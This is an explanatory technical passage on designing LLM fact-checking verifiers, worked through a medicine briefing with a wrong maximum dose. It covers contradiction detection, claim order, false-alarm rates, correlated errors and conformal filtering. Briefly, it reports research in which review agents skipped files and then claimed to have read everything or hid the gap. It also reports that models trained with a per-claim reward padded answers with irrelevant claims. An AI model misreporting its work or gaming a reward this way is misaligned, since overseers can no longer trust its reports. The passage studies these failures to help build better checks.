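The verifier could skip extraction and, in a single request, give an LLM the entire briefing and the leaflet and ask it to list the errors. Checking claim by claim takes far more work. The Google set-up that Metropolitansky and Larson used makes five queries per claim and keeps three results from each. For the briefing's 100 claims, that is 500 queries and up to 1,500 results.

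Reading everything together also gives the LLM a chance to detect conflicts between distant passages. If claim 12 implies a maximum of 40 mg and claim 63 conflicts with it, a verifier that checks one claim at a time can't detect the conflict. Comparing every pair of claims could reveal it, but 100 claims make 4,950 pairs.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs find contradictions within a document in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They used 449 documents that each contained one inconsistent sentence and 442 consistent ones, averaging about 38 sentences. The LLM had to say whether each document contradicted itself and quote the sentences responsible. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o detected 76.3% of the inconsistent documents and quoted the right sentence in 70.3% of those, or 53.6% of all inconsistent documents (0.763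 × 0.703). It also reported a contradiction in 39.9% of the consistent documents.

To find more of the right sentences, Tan and colleagues devised a method called *redact-and-retry*:

1. The LLM reads the document and quotes the sentences it considers inconsistent.
2. The program deletes those sentences and gives the LLM what remains.
3. This repeats until the LLM reports no more contradictions.
4. In a last request, the LLM reviews all the quoted sentences and keeps those it still considers inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

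Before the final review, GPT-4o quoted the right sentence in 63.4% of the inconsistent documents, but it quoted an average of 6.4 sentences per document. The review cut this to 2.3 sentences and reduced the success rate to 57.1%. The full method beat the plain prompt by 3.5 percentage points but needed about four extra requests per document. It didn't reduce false alarms, because whether a document counts as inconsistent depends only on the first reading. The simpler method of asking GPT-4o to reconsider its answer cut false alarms from 39.9% to 14.4%, but found the right sentence in only 49.0% of the inconsistent documents.

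Documents with two contradictions were much harder. Tan and colleagues made 224 of them by joining inconsistent documents in pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o never quoted both inconsistent sentences. Redact-and-retry found both in 35.1% of the documents before the final review and in 5.4% after it. A verifier using the plain prompt on a briefing might therefore report a harmless conflict between two storage temperatures and never mention the dose.

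Redaction can hide an error when one sentence is involved in two problems. If the first reading quotes claim 12 because it conflicts with something else, the program deletes claim 12, which is also the only line in the briefing that contradicts the 400 mg figure.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better, but an AI agent that opens files with tools may not read all of the text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents reported 83.2% of them when they had read all the lines that revealed the defect, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. The scenarios were deliberately demanding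 because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 67.9% isn't a typical rate for all reviews. Even with the briefing in its prompt, a verifier that has to open the leaflet itself could skip the page on dosage.

Length matters even for text inside the prompt, as later tests with planted errors show. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI agents, extracts claims in batches partly because LLMs tend to lose track of material in the middle of long inputs. Its verification covers an estimated 91% of checkable claims, which would leave about nine unchecked in the briefing.

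The two approaches fail in different cases, so it makes sense to search for evidence on every claim, then read the whole briefing once for conflicts between claims. The extra reading adds little work, but with a false-alarm rate like GPT-4o's, its findings should be checked against evidence before the patient sees them.

### When every claim is true

A text can be false because of the order of its claims, even when each claim is true. Suppose the leaflet tells patients who are switching medicines to stop the old tablets, wait two weeks and start the new ones. A briefing could list the same three actions in the order start, wait, stop. An extractor would produce three claims, each supported by the leaflet, but a patient who followed the briefing would take both medicines together for two weeks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can't detect when the steps of a procedure are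 out of order.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built around this problem. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and later she goes out with John. If the outing is told first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text by adding one event at a time as if it came next. The researchers measured the shuffling as the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

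shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order ÷ n(n − 1)/2

The easiest version reversed 80% to 90% of event pairs, and the hardest reversed only 5% to 15%. Annotators read 200 of the altered texts and found that, at each difficulty level, at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

A checker then scored how well each text matched its source. The table shows the percentage chance that a correct summary scores higher than an altered one, so random scoring would give 50.

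| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even though it used the same model as the whole-text check. The weakness is in the method, because a checker that only checks each claim separately won't lower the score when all of them are true.

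DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks both kinds one by one. It then lists the correct events in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives, and compares the lists:

score = α × (share of events that are correct) × (agreement in order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are correct)

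The weight α is the share of facts that are events. This made DoveScore much better than FActScore, but only about one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini to read the whole text. The tests used small models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do when reading the whole text.

True statements can also mislead in ways other than their order. A more general approach would be to have an LLM write down what a reader is likely to conclude, such as "take both medicines for two weeks", and check that as a separate claim. The verifier would need a standard for such conclusions. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a strict one, under which a single accurate post must make the conclusion necessarily true. That guards against stories assembled from fragments, but it would also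 reject sound inferences from two facts, such as inferring a maximum of 40 mg a day from "10 mg per tablet" and "no more than four a day".

### Checks that cost little

Ordinary code can catch some of these losses without another LLM request by confirming that every sentence the verifier quotes from the briefing or the leaflet occurs there. Tan and colleagues found that LLMs don't always copy sentences exactly, so they accepted a quotation if its word overlap with a sentence in the document gave a similarity of at least 0.8. That threshold is reasonable for scoring an experiment but dangerous for checking doses. If every word counted equally, a ten-word sentence with "40" in place of "400" would have a similarity of 0.9 and pass. The code should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation but require every number and unit to match. This check only rules out invented or altered evidence,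 because a genuine quotation can still be about the wrong formulation.

The other check is to count the verdicts. If 100 claims go in, 100 verdicts should come out with matching identification numbers, and any claim without a verdict should be marked "undecided". Verdicts can go missing when, for example, an LLM reaches its output limit halfway through the list. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* reports how many of its 1,000 claims received a valid judgment, and gives accuracy for all claims and for judged claims alone. Without the number of valid judgments, a system could look accurate because it never finished the hard cases.

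Counting verdicts doesn't reveal claims that the extractor missed. To find them, the code can list every sentence that yielded no claims. It can also search the briefing for numbers followed by a unit and check that each one appears in a claim. If "400 mg" is in the briefing but not in any claim, the verifier has lost claim 63 and can go back to extract it.

These counts should come from the program's own logs. Smyth and colleagues found that in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

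## Setting the alarm threshold when nearly every claim is true

A verifier is rarely certain that a claim is false. More often it has a score for how doubtful the claim looks, and its designer picks a threshold above which a claim gets a flag. A lower threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate, and in a text like the briefing almost every claim is a chance for a false alarm. (A dose claim may deserve a lower threshold than a storage claim, because missing it does more harm.)

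### How many flags are right

Suppose the verifier has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and checks many briefings that each contain 99 true claims and one false one. It then averages 0.9 correct flags (1 × 0.90) and 4.95 false alarms (99 × 0.05) per briefing, so its precision is 0.9 ÷ 5.85, or about 15%.

In the table, recall stays at 90% while the false-alarm rate falls. The last column is for a different text, in which all 100 claims are true, assuming that the verifier's mistakes are independent.

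| False-alarm rate | False flags per briefing | Precision of flags | Error-free texts with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 15% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 48% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 65% | 61% |
| 0.23% | 0.23 | 80% | 79% |

For four flags in five to be right, the verifier can wrongly flag only about one true claim in 440. Better recall hardly helps. Even if the verifier caught every false claim, precision at a 5% false-alarm rate would be only 17%. The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

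odds that a flagged claim is false = (false claims ÷ true claims) × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

For the briefing at a 5% false-alarm rate, the odds that a flagged claim is false are (1 ÷ 99) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05), or 18 to 99. In a test set where half the claims are false, the first factor is 1 and the odds are 18 to 1, so the same verifier has a precision of 95%. A developer who measured precision on such a test would expect nearly every flag to be right, but most flags on real briefings would be wrong.

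The last column depends most on the assumption that mistakes are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that when a verifier marks several answers to one question during a model's training, its errors tend to occur together, though differences in difficulty between questions may explain some of this. Errors could also cluster in briefings. Suppose the verifier loads the wrong leaflet for one briefing in ten, flags half the true claims in it, and raises no other false alarms. Its average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but 90% of error-free texts now get no flags, instead of 0.6%. A designer should therefore check how false alarms are spread across texts as well as their average rate.

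### Longer reviews in the CriticGPT study

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early OpenAI study, shows how a designer can adjust this trade-off when the verifier writes a review instead of giving scores. It describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and ranked different reviews of it. A *reward model* learned to predict the contractors' ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.

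CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, typically for about 50 minutes per example. It was more likely to catch a bug when its review listed more problems, but longer reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented problems.

McAleese and colleagues controlled the length with a search procedure:

1. The program makes CriticGPT begin a comment by quoting part of the code, and samples four versions of the review.
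2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes CriticGPT add another comment to each of these, again in four versions, and keeps the best two of the eight. It does this until there have been four rounds in all, which gives 28 reviews.
4. From the 28, the program picks the review with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of comments

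The length modifier works like a threshold. In an invented example, a four-comment review has a reward score of 2.0, and adding a doubtful fifth comment lowers it to 1.7. With a modifier of 0.2 per comment, the shorter review wins by 2.8 to 2.7, but at 0.4 the longer one wins by 3.7 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used four comments for most of their results. They didn't know which setting was best for training models, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process at each one.

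Most of that code contained a known bug, so the results don't show how CriticGPT would do when errors are rare. Another experiment is closer to the briefing. It ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated such answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore helped find bad answers among apparently good ones, but contractors didn't judge about three in four of the problems it reported to be serious.

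Newer models haven't removed the trade-off. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and scripts, and had several LLMs review them. GPT-5.4 found 38% of the errors, and 29% of its findings matched a planted error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found 20%, but 35% of its findings matched. The true precision is probably higher for both, because Song counted reports of real errors that weren't planted as false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it reported that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A verifier could make the same mistake about a newly approved medicine.

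### A second check on the flagged claims

The verifier can recheck its flags before showing them instead of raising the threshold. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags only about six claims per briefing, few enough to give each one a longer search, a stronger model or a human reviewer. When contractors in the CriticGPT study started from CriticGPT's review and deleted the comments they disagreed with, the final reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented ones.

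Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. The briefing then has 0.81 correct flags and 0.495 false ones on average, so precision rises from 15% to 62%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second check rejects some correct flags and can't recover the false claims that the first one missed. In the table above, a single check with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% produces the same number of false flags with a recall of 90%. A second check is therefore worth adding only if raising the first check's threshold to reach that 0.5% rate would lower recall by more than nine points.

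### Why a second run of the same model adds less

The easiest second check is to run the same verifier again and show a flag only if both runs raise it. If the runs were independent, the average briefing would have 0.81 correct flags (0.90²) and about 0.25 false ones (99 × 0.05²), for a precision of 77%.

But the second run has the same knowledge as the first and usually reads the same evidence. If a confusing sentence in the leaflet makes the first run reject a true claim, it will often mislead the second run too. For a false-alarm rate *f* and a correlation *ρ* between the two runs,

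share of true claims flagged twice = f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

If each run wrongly flags 5% of true claims (*f*) and the correlation between runs (*ρ*) is 0.4, about 2.15% of true claims are flagged by both runs, or 2.1 false flags per briefing. Precision is then only 28%, even after counting the correct flags that correlation helps to keep.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic even for different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

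effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong at once. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so agreement may be more reliable for claims as definite as a dose.

Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single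 model scored 90.5%.

Two runs of one model probably have even more in common. In Song's experiment, separate reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from adding a stronger model. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews against the raw output. The experiment measured how many errors two reviews find between them, not how well one review can reject the other's false alarms.

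Each additional check helps less than the one before. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains this mathematically for answers that must pass several checks. The wrong answers that pass the first check are disproportionately those that this type of check can't detect, so they tend to pass the next one too. In one of Han's examples, half the answers start out wrong, and each check on its own passes 30% of the wrong ones. Five independent checks would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong, while five checks with a correlation of 0.3 would leave 4.7% wrong. These results come from theory and simulated data, but the same reasoning applies to true claims that the verifier keeps flagging.

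Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same type. For claim 63, the first check could use the manufacturer's leaflet, and the second could find the dose in the regulator's product information and compare the two numbers with ordinary code. The second check would then be unlikely to repeat a misreading of the leaflet.

### Setting the threshold from a tolerable share of wrong flags

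A designer can also decide what share of flags may be wrong and calculate the threshold from that. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags in a text that are wrong, where a text with no flags counts as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method keeps this rate at or below a chosen level, *q*.

The method needs a *p-value* for each claim, which is the chance that a true claim would look at least as doubtful as this one. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, estimate p-values by ranking a new case against a *calibration set* of cases known to be correct. For the briefing, the calibration set would consist of claims that people have confirmed to be true:

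p-value = (1 + calibration claims that look at least as doubtful) ÷ (1 + all calibration claims)

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to identify documents that a model may have been trained on. Applied to a briefing of 100 claims with *q* at 10%, the steps are:

1. Calculate the p-value of every claim and sort the claims from the smallest p-value to the largest.
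2. Give each rank a limit equal to rank × *q* ÷ number of claims. Here the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on.
3. Find the lowest claim in the list whose p-value is no higher than its limit.
4. Flag that claim and every claim above it.

The start of the list might look like this (the p-values are invented):

| Rank | Claim | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Flagged |
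| 2 | 88 | 0.008 | 0.002 | Not flagged |
| 3 | 17 | 0.019 | 0.003 | Not flagged |
| 4 | 41 | 0.030 | 0.004 | Not flagged |

An ordinary cut-off of 0.05 would have flagged all four. The procedure flags only claim 63, and it would have missed that claim too if its p-value had been 0.002. False claims are easier to flag when there are more of them. If ten claims had p-values of 0.01, the procedure would flag all ten, because the limit for rank 10 is 0.01. A single false claim has to meet the strictest limit, which is the same as in the Bonferroni correction. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes this older method as limiting the chance of even one false positive.

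With this way of estimating p-values, the smallest possible value is 1 ÷ (1 + number of calibration claims), so reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 calibration claims. With exactly 999, claim 63 is flagged only if it looks more doubtful than all of them. With 9,999, it could still be flagged if up to nine looked at least as doubtful.

Testing fewer claims reduces the work. Before seeing any scores, the designer can select the ten claims that could do the most harm. The first limit then rises to 0.01, and 99 calibration claims are enough. Choosing the ten most doubtful claims after seeing the scores would invalidate the calculation.

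More than 10% of all flags can be wrong even when the false discovery rate is below 10%. Suppose the procedure flags claim 63, the false one, in only 20% of briefings and, independently, wrongly flags one true claim in 10% of them. One flag in three is then wrong, but the false discovery rate is only about 9%, because it averages the share of wrong flags over all briefings, and most briefings have no flags and count as zero. In an error-free text, any flag is wrong, so a 10% limit on the false discovery rate means that at most 10% of such texts can get one.

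The guarantee also depends on the calibration claims being *exchangeable* with the true claims in the briefing, which roughly means that the scores of both groups behave as if they were drawn at random from the same pool. If the calibration claims are about common medicines and the briefing is about a new one, the verifier may find little evidence even for the briefing's true claims. Those claims would then look more doubtful than the calibration claims, and the verifier would raise too many false alarms.

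### What the published guarantees cover

Several methods for checking LLM answers use this kind of statistics, but they limit different quantities. The table shows what each method keeps at or below 10% and a useless way to meet that limit.

| Method | What stays at or below 10% | A useless way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several scores for one answer | The chance of flagging a correct answer | Flag nothing |
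| Testing many claims together | The expected share of flags that are wrong | Flag nothing |
| Limiting errors among the claims that remain | The expected share of remaining claims that are false | Leave the briefing unchanged |
| Conformal factuality | The chance that any remaining claim is false | Delete every claim |

Li and colleagues sample 20 answers to the same question and calculate several scores for how much the answers differ. They convert each score to a p-value and combine the p-values with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that allows the scores to be related. If the calibration set is large enough and representative, the false-alarm rate will very probably stay below the chosen limit. But that limit applies to one answer at a time, so a verifier that treated each claim in the briefing as a separate answer and used a 10% limit could produce about ten false flags.

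The calibration examples also have to be correct. Li and colleagues judged this by word overlap with a reference answer, which can accept an answer with the wrong dose. The scores can also miss repeated errors, because a model that gives the same wrong dose 20 times looks consistent.

**Testing many claims together.** *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to individual claims, though the claims are numbers that AI agents exchange while running a simulated electricity grid. Its verifier compares each number with measurements and a model of the grid's physics. When the simulation contained no planted errors, the false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of its target. That is close enough for most purposes, but if a verifier that needs a rate of 0.23% overshot by that much, its rate would be 0.40% and its precision on the briefing would fall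 from 80% to 69%.

The most harmful planted error in the simulations was a mistake of unit or scale, like the one in claim 63, and the verifier prevented the damage. It still missed most outdated messages whose numbers agreed with one another. The guarantee limits false flags, so it would hold even if the verifier missed every such message.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "false discovery rate", but for the share of false claims among those that a filter keeps. In tests on medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, its method kept this share at or below each target while retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. *IntroConformal* (2026) sets a similar limit for answers about images. Neither limit would help the patient much, because only 1% of the claims in the briefing are false. With a target of 10%,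 the filter could keep all 100 claims, including the wrong dose.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, has the stricter aim of deleting doubtful claims so that, for at least a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* The program splits each calibration answer into claims, scores how likely each claim is to be true, and finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from that answer. It then chooses a single threshold high enough to remove every false claim from about 90% of the calibration answers. In a new answer, it deletes the claims that don't score above this threshold and joins the rest into a text.

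At the 90% level, this takes as few as nine calibration answers, compared with the 999 claims above. But someone has to check every claim in those answers, and nine 100-claim briefings contain 900 claims. With only nine briefings, the program would also have to use the highest threshold that any of them required.

The main drawback is the loss of true claims. A calibration briefing with one very convincing false claim needs a threshold above that claim's score, and that threshold also deletes every true claim that scores below it. If convincing errors like claim 63 are common in the calibration set, the filter may have to delete the advice about food too. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of what remains depends on the accuracy of the scores and the number of false claims in the original answer.

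Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, maths problems and general questions. When they required high factuality, the filter often left answers empty or uninformative. Standard scoring counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claims, so they also measured how often the filter left any text and whether that text contained enough to answer the question. The guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration questions and when the researchers added distracting material. Small models trained to judge whether a source supports a claim scored claims at least as well as prompted LLMs, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

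Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. If the filter deletes "each tablet contains 10 mg" but keeps "so take no more than four a day", the reason for the instruction is missing. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method that maps how claims depend on one another and keeps a claim only with the claims that support it. This method needs a correct map, which may not be available. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by steering the model towards answers whose claims all have high scores. These answers were more useful than filtered ones at the same target level of factuality, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another.

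Even when deletion works, it doesn't correct the error. If the system deletes claim 63 from a briefing, the patient won't see the 400 mg figure, but also won't learn that the maximum is 40 mg. A patient who has already read the original briefing won't learn from the deletion that the dose was wrong.

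## Deciding which verdicts to show and which to withhold

Deleting a false dose doesn't give the patient the right one, and the warning is easy to miss in a list of all 100 verdicts. A verifier can avoid both problems by showing a few verdicts and *withholding* the others, which means it checks those claims but doesn't show their verdicts at first. The designer needs a rule for choosing which verdicts to show, and has to decide whether the verifier applies it before or after checking the claims.

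### Filtering before or after checking

A verifier that filters first selects the claims relevant to the patient's question about food, perhaps 30 of the 100, and checks only those. A verifier that checks first gets a verdict on all 100 claims, then withholds the verdicts on claims that are both true and irrelevant.

Because the patient asked about food, the filter may drop the dose claim. Suppose it drops it 40% of the time, and the verifier flags 90% of the false claims it checks. Recall is then 54% (0.60 × 0.90), compared with 90% if the verifier checks every claim. Even a verifier that caught every error it checked could reach only 60%, and nobody would notice the missed errors, because a dropped claim gets no verdict.

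Improving the filter could make this worse. The maximum dose has nothing to do with food, so a filter that judged relevance to the question perfectly would always drop claim 63. A filter could select potentially harmful claims instead, but the harm depends partly on the size of the error, which is unknown until the verifier compares the claim with the leaflet. If the briefing gave a maximum of 41 mg instead of 40, the error would hardly matter, while 400 mg could put the patient in hospital.

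Filtering first does save work. At five searches per claim, it takes 150 searches instead of 500. It also leaves fewer true claims to flag by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average briefing would have about 1.5 false flags instead of five. (A designer can get some of that benefit after checking too, by showing only the flags that would matter if they were right.)

Whether the extra checks are worth paying for depends on how common dangerous errors are. Suppose one briefing in 1,000 contains one. Over 1,000 briefings, filtering first saves 70,000 checks but misses 0.36 more of these errors on average. Checking everything therefore takes about 194,000 extra checks for each additional error it catches, or roughly $1,900 at one cent per check. That seems cheap for catching an error that could put someone in hospital, but a lot to pay for catching a wrong release date in an article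 about a film.

A checker can save money without filtering claims by relevance. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a checker that first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and accepts whatever the page supports. An LLM then writes a Google query for each remaining claim and compares the claim with the top five results. For the briefing, the checker could start with the leaflet instead. If the leaflet supported 85 of the claims, only 15 would need a search, including claim 63, because the leaflet gives 40 mg. This saves effort on claims that are easy to confirm, whatever the patient asked. However, a claim wrongly accepted at the first stage is never checked again.

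### Two systems that filter first

Researchers at Google DeepMind published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 to score long answers written by LLMs. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and uses an LLM to judge whether the claim is relevant enough to check before searching Google for evidence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) repeats an example that SAFE's developers used to justify the relevance step, in which someone asks about the Eiffel Tower and the answer also states that the Nile is in Egypt.

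The step makes sense in a scoring tool because it guards against padding answers with true but irrelevant statements. Song and colleagues never saw such padding in their experiments, but the more recent *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found it when testing five methods of training LLMs to be more accurate. One method rewarded a model for every claim that evidence supported, and 36% of the biographies it then wrote contained true claims that didn't address the prompt. When irrelevant claims no longer counted towards the score, the models that wrote long answers scored 4 to 15 percentage points lower.

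However, relevance filters also discard many relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, one question asked how castles looked at their peak and whether any were especially beautiful. The answer named a castle in Siracusa, and SAFE discarded the claim about when it was built. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, then compared an LLM filter's decisions with the labels both people agreed on. The filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Both tests were small and they used different filters, but in each, around half of the discarded claims were relevant.

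SAFE's filter didn't save much work either. It removed 11% of the claims before lookup, but it needed an LLM request for every claim.

A related problem arises when relevance and truth share one label. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a modified version of SAFE that classifies each claim as supported, irrelevant or unsupported. If it classified claim 63 as irrelevant, the record wouldn't show that the dose was false. Recording relevance and the verdict in separate fields would avoid this.

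A more recent system gives its checker an instruction instead of a separate filter. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine commercial AI systems that search the web and write long reports. An AI agent checks the reports, with the instruction "Do not verify every sentence; focus on the core, publicly verifiable claims." Expense is a good reason to limit the checking. With 100 reports from each system, the agent still checked about 50,000 statements, and it could take up to 30 turns with up to ten tool calls per turn.

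Checking the main claims is probably enough to compare systems. The share of statements that the agent judged right ranged from 58.9% to 82.3%, and one missed error in one report would barely change those figures. But the choice of claims could still affect the ranking. The agent checked about 1.7 statements per thousand characters in Gemini's long reports and 4.6 in DeepSeek's short ones. The long reports may have contained fewer facts per page, or the agent may have skipped more of their facts.

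The agent might keep claim 63 under this instruction, because the prompt also includes an instruction to focus on numbers. But the agent decides which claims count as "core", and its input includes the user's request. In a briefing about taking a medicine with food, it might treat the dose as a side issue, as an LLM applying VITAL's importance labels very likely would. That kind of omission is acceptable in SAFE and *DeepResearchEval* because they average over many claims, but not in a verifier that has to protect one patient from one wrong dose.

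### What to do with each verdict

Once the verifier has a verdict on every claim, it can separately assess whether each claim is relevant to the question. The table is a starting point for deciding what to include in the first message.

| Verdict | Relevant to the question | Irrelevant to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Withhold, unless the reader is likely to doubt the claim | Withhold, unless doubting it could do harm |
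| Contradicted | Show it with the correct information | Show it if the possible harm is large enough; otherwise rank it low |
| Undecided | Say that the verifier couldn't confirm it | Show it only if an error could do serious harm |

The briefing's advice about food is supported and relevant, so the patient needs no message about it unless there is reason to think they will doubt it. Most claims about storage are supported but irrelevant to the question. Claim 63 is contradicted and also irrelevant, so whether to show the patient its verdict depends on how much harm the claim could cause.

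The table leaves open how much harm is enough.

### Weighing harm against attention

A simple rule is to show a verdict if

probability that the claim is false × harm if the reader believes it > cost of the reader's attention

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the burden of reading one short message equals 1 unit of harm. The verifier assigns a 20% chance that the dose claim is false, and a patient who believed a wrong maximum dose would suffer 500 units of harm on average. In another briefing, the verifier assigns a 95% chance that the manufacturer's founding year is wrong, but believing it would do only 0.5 units of harm.

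| Claim | Probability of falsehood | Harm | Product | Result at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose, doubtful | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | Show |
| Founding year, almost certainly wrong | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | Withhold |
| Maximum dose, undecided | 0.018 | 500 | 9 | Show |
| Morning or evening use, undecided | 0.018 | 2 | 0.036 | Withhold |

This rule ranks the dose first by a factor of more than 200, whereas a verifier that ranked claims only by how likely they were to be false would put the founding year first.

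The 1.8% for undecided claims comes from the Factcheck-Bench searches described earlier, which failed about 1.8 times as often for false claims as for true ones. In a briefing with one false claim and 99 true ones, a failed search therefore raises the odds that a claim is false from 1:99 to 1.8:99, or about 1.8%. This chance is small, but it justifies telling the patient that the verifier couldn't confirm the maximum dose.

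With a 20% probability of being false, the dose claim is probably true, so the message shouldn't call it false. It could tell the patient to ask a pharmacist about the maximum dose before taking more tablets. If a longer check raises the probability to 95%, the verifier can flag the claim as false and give the correct dose.

The rule leaves out the harm that a mistaken message can do. If 400 mg were correct, a patient might take too little of the medicine, and suppose that would do 20 units of harm. With an 80% chance that the claim is true, this adds 16 to the downside of showing the message, for a total of 17. The benefit could also be smaller, because not every reader will notice the message. If half do, it falls from 100 to 50, which is still well above 17. But for a claim with a product of 9, like the undecided dose, the harm from unnecessary alarm could reverse the decision.

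As messages accumulate, alert fatigue also makes it harder for readers to attend to each one. A verifier should therefore rank all the results that pass the rule and show the most important first, instead of deciding on each one independently.

### Who estimates the harm

The verifier's own LLM could estimate the harm, but its estimate might be wrong for the same reason as its verdict. A model that lacks information about the medicine's strength could accept 400 mg and also rate the claim as harmless. It would be safer for pharmacists to set harm levels in advance for each type of claim, so that any claim about a maximum dose gets a harm level of 500, whatever the number in the text. Some types would need exceptions. Storage advice matters little for most tablets, but it matters for a medicine that spoils outside a refrigerator.

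These estimates can often be rough. At a 20% probability of falsehood, the dose claim passes the rule if the harm is above 5, so an estimate of 500 could be almost 100 times too high without changing the result. The estimates need more care when the probability times the harm is close to 1. If a verifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks the dose claim and doesn't flag it, the claim still has about a 0.1% chance of being false. The product is then about 0.5 if the harm is 500, but just over 1 if the harm is 1,000, in which case the patient would get a reminder to confirm a dose that is almost certainly right.

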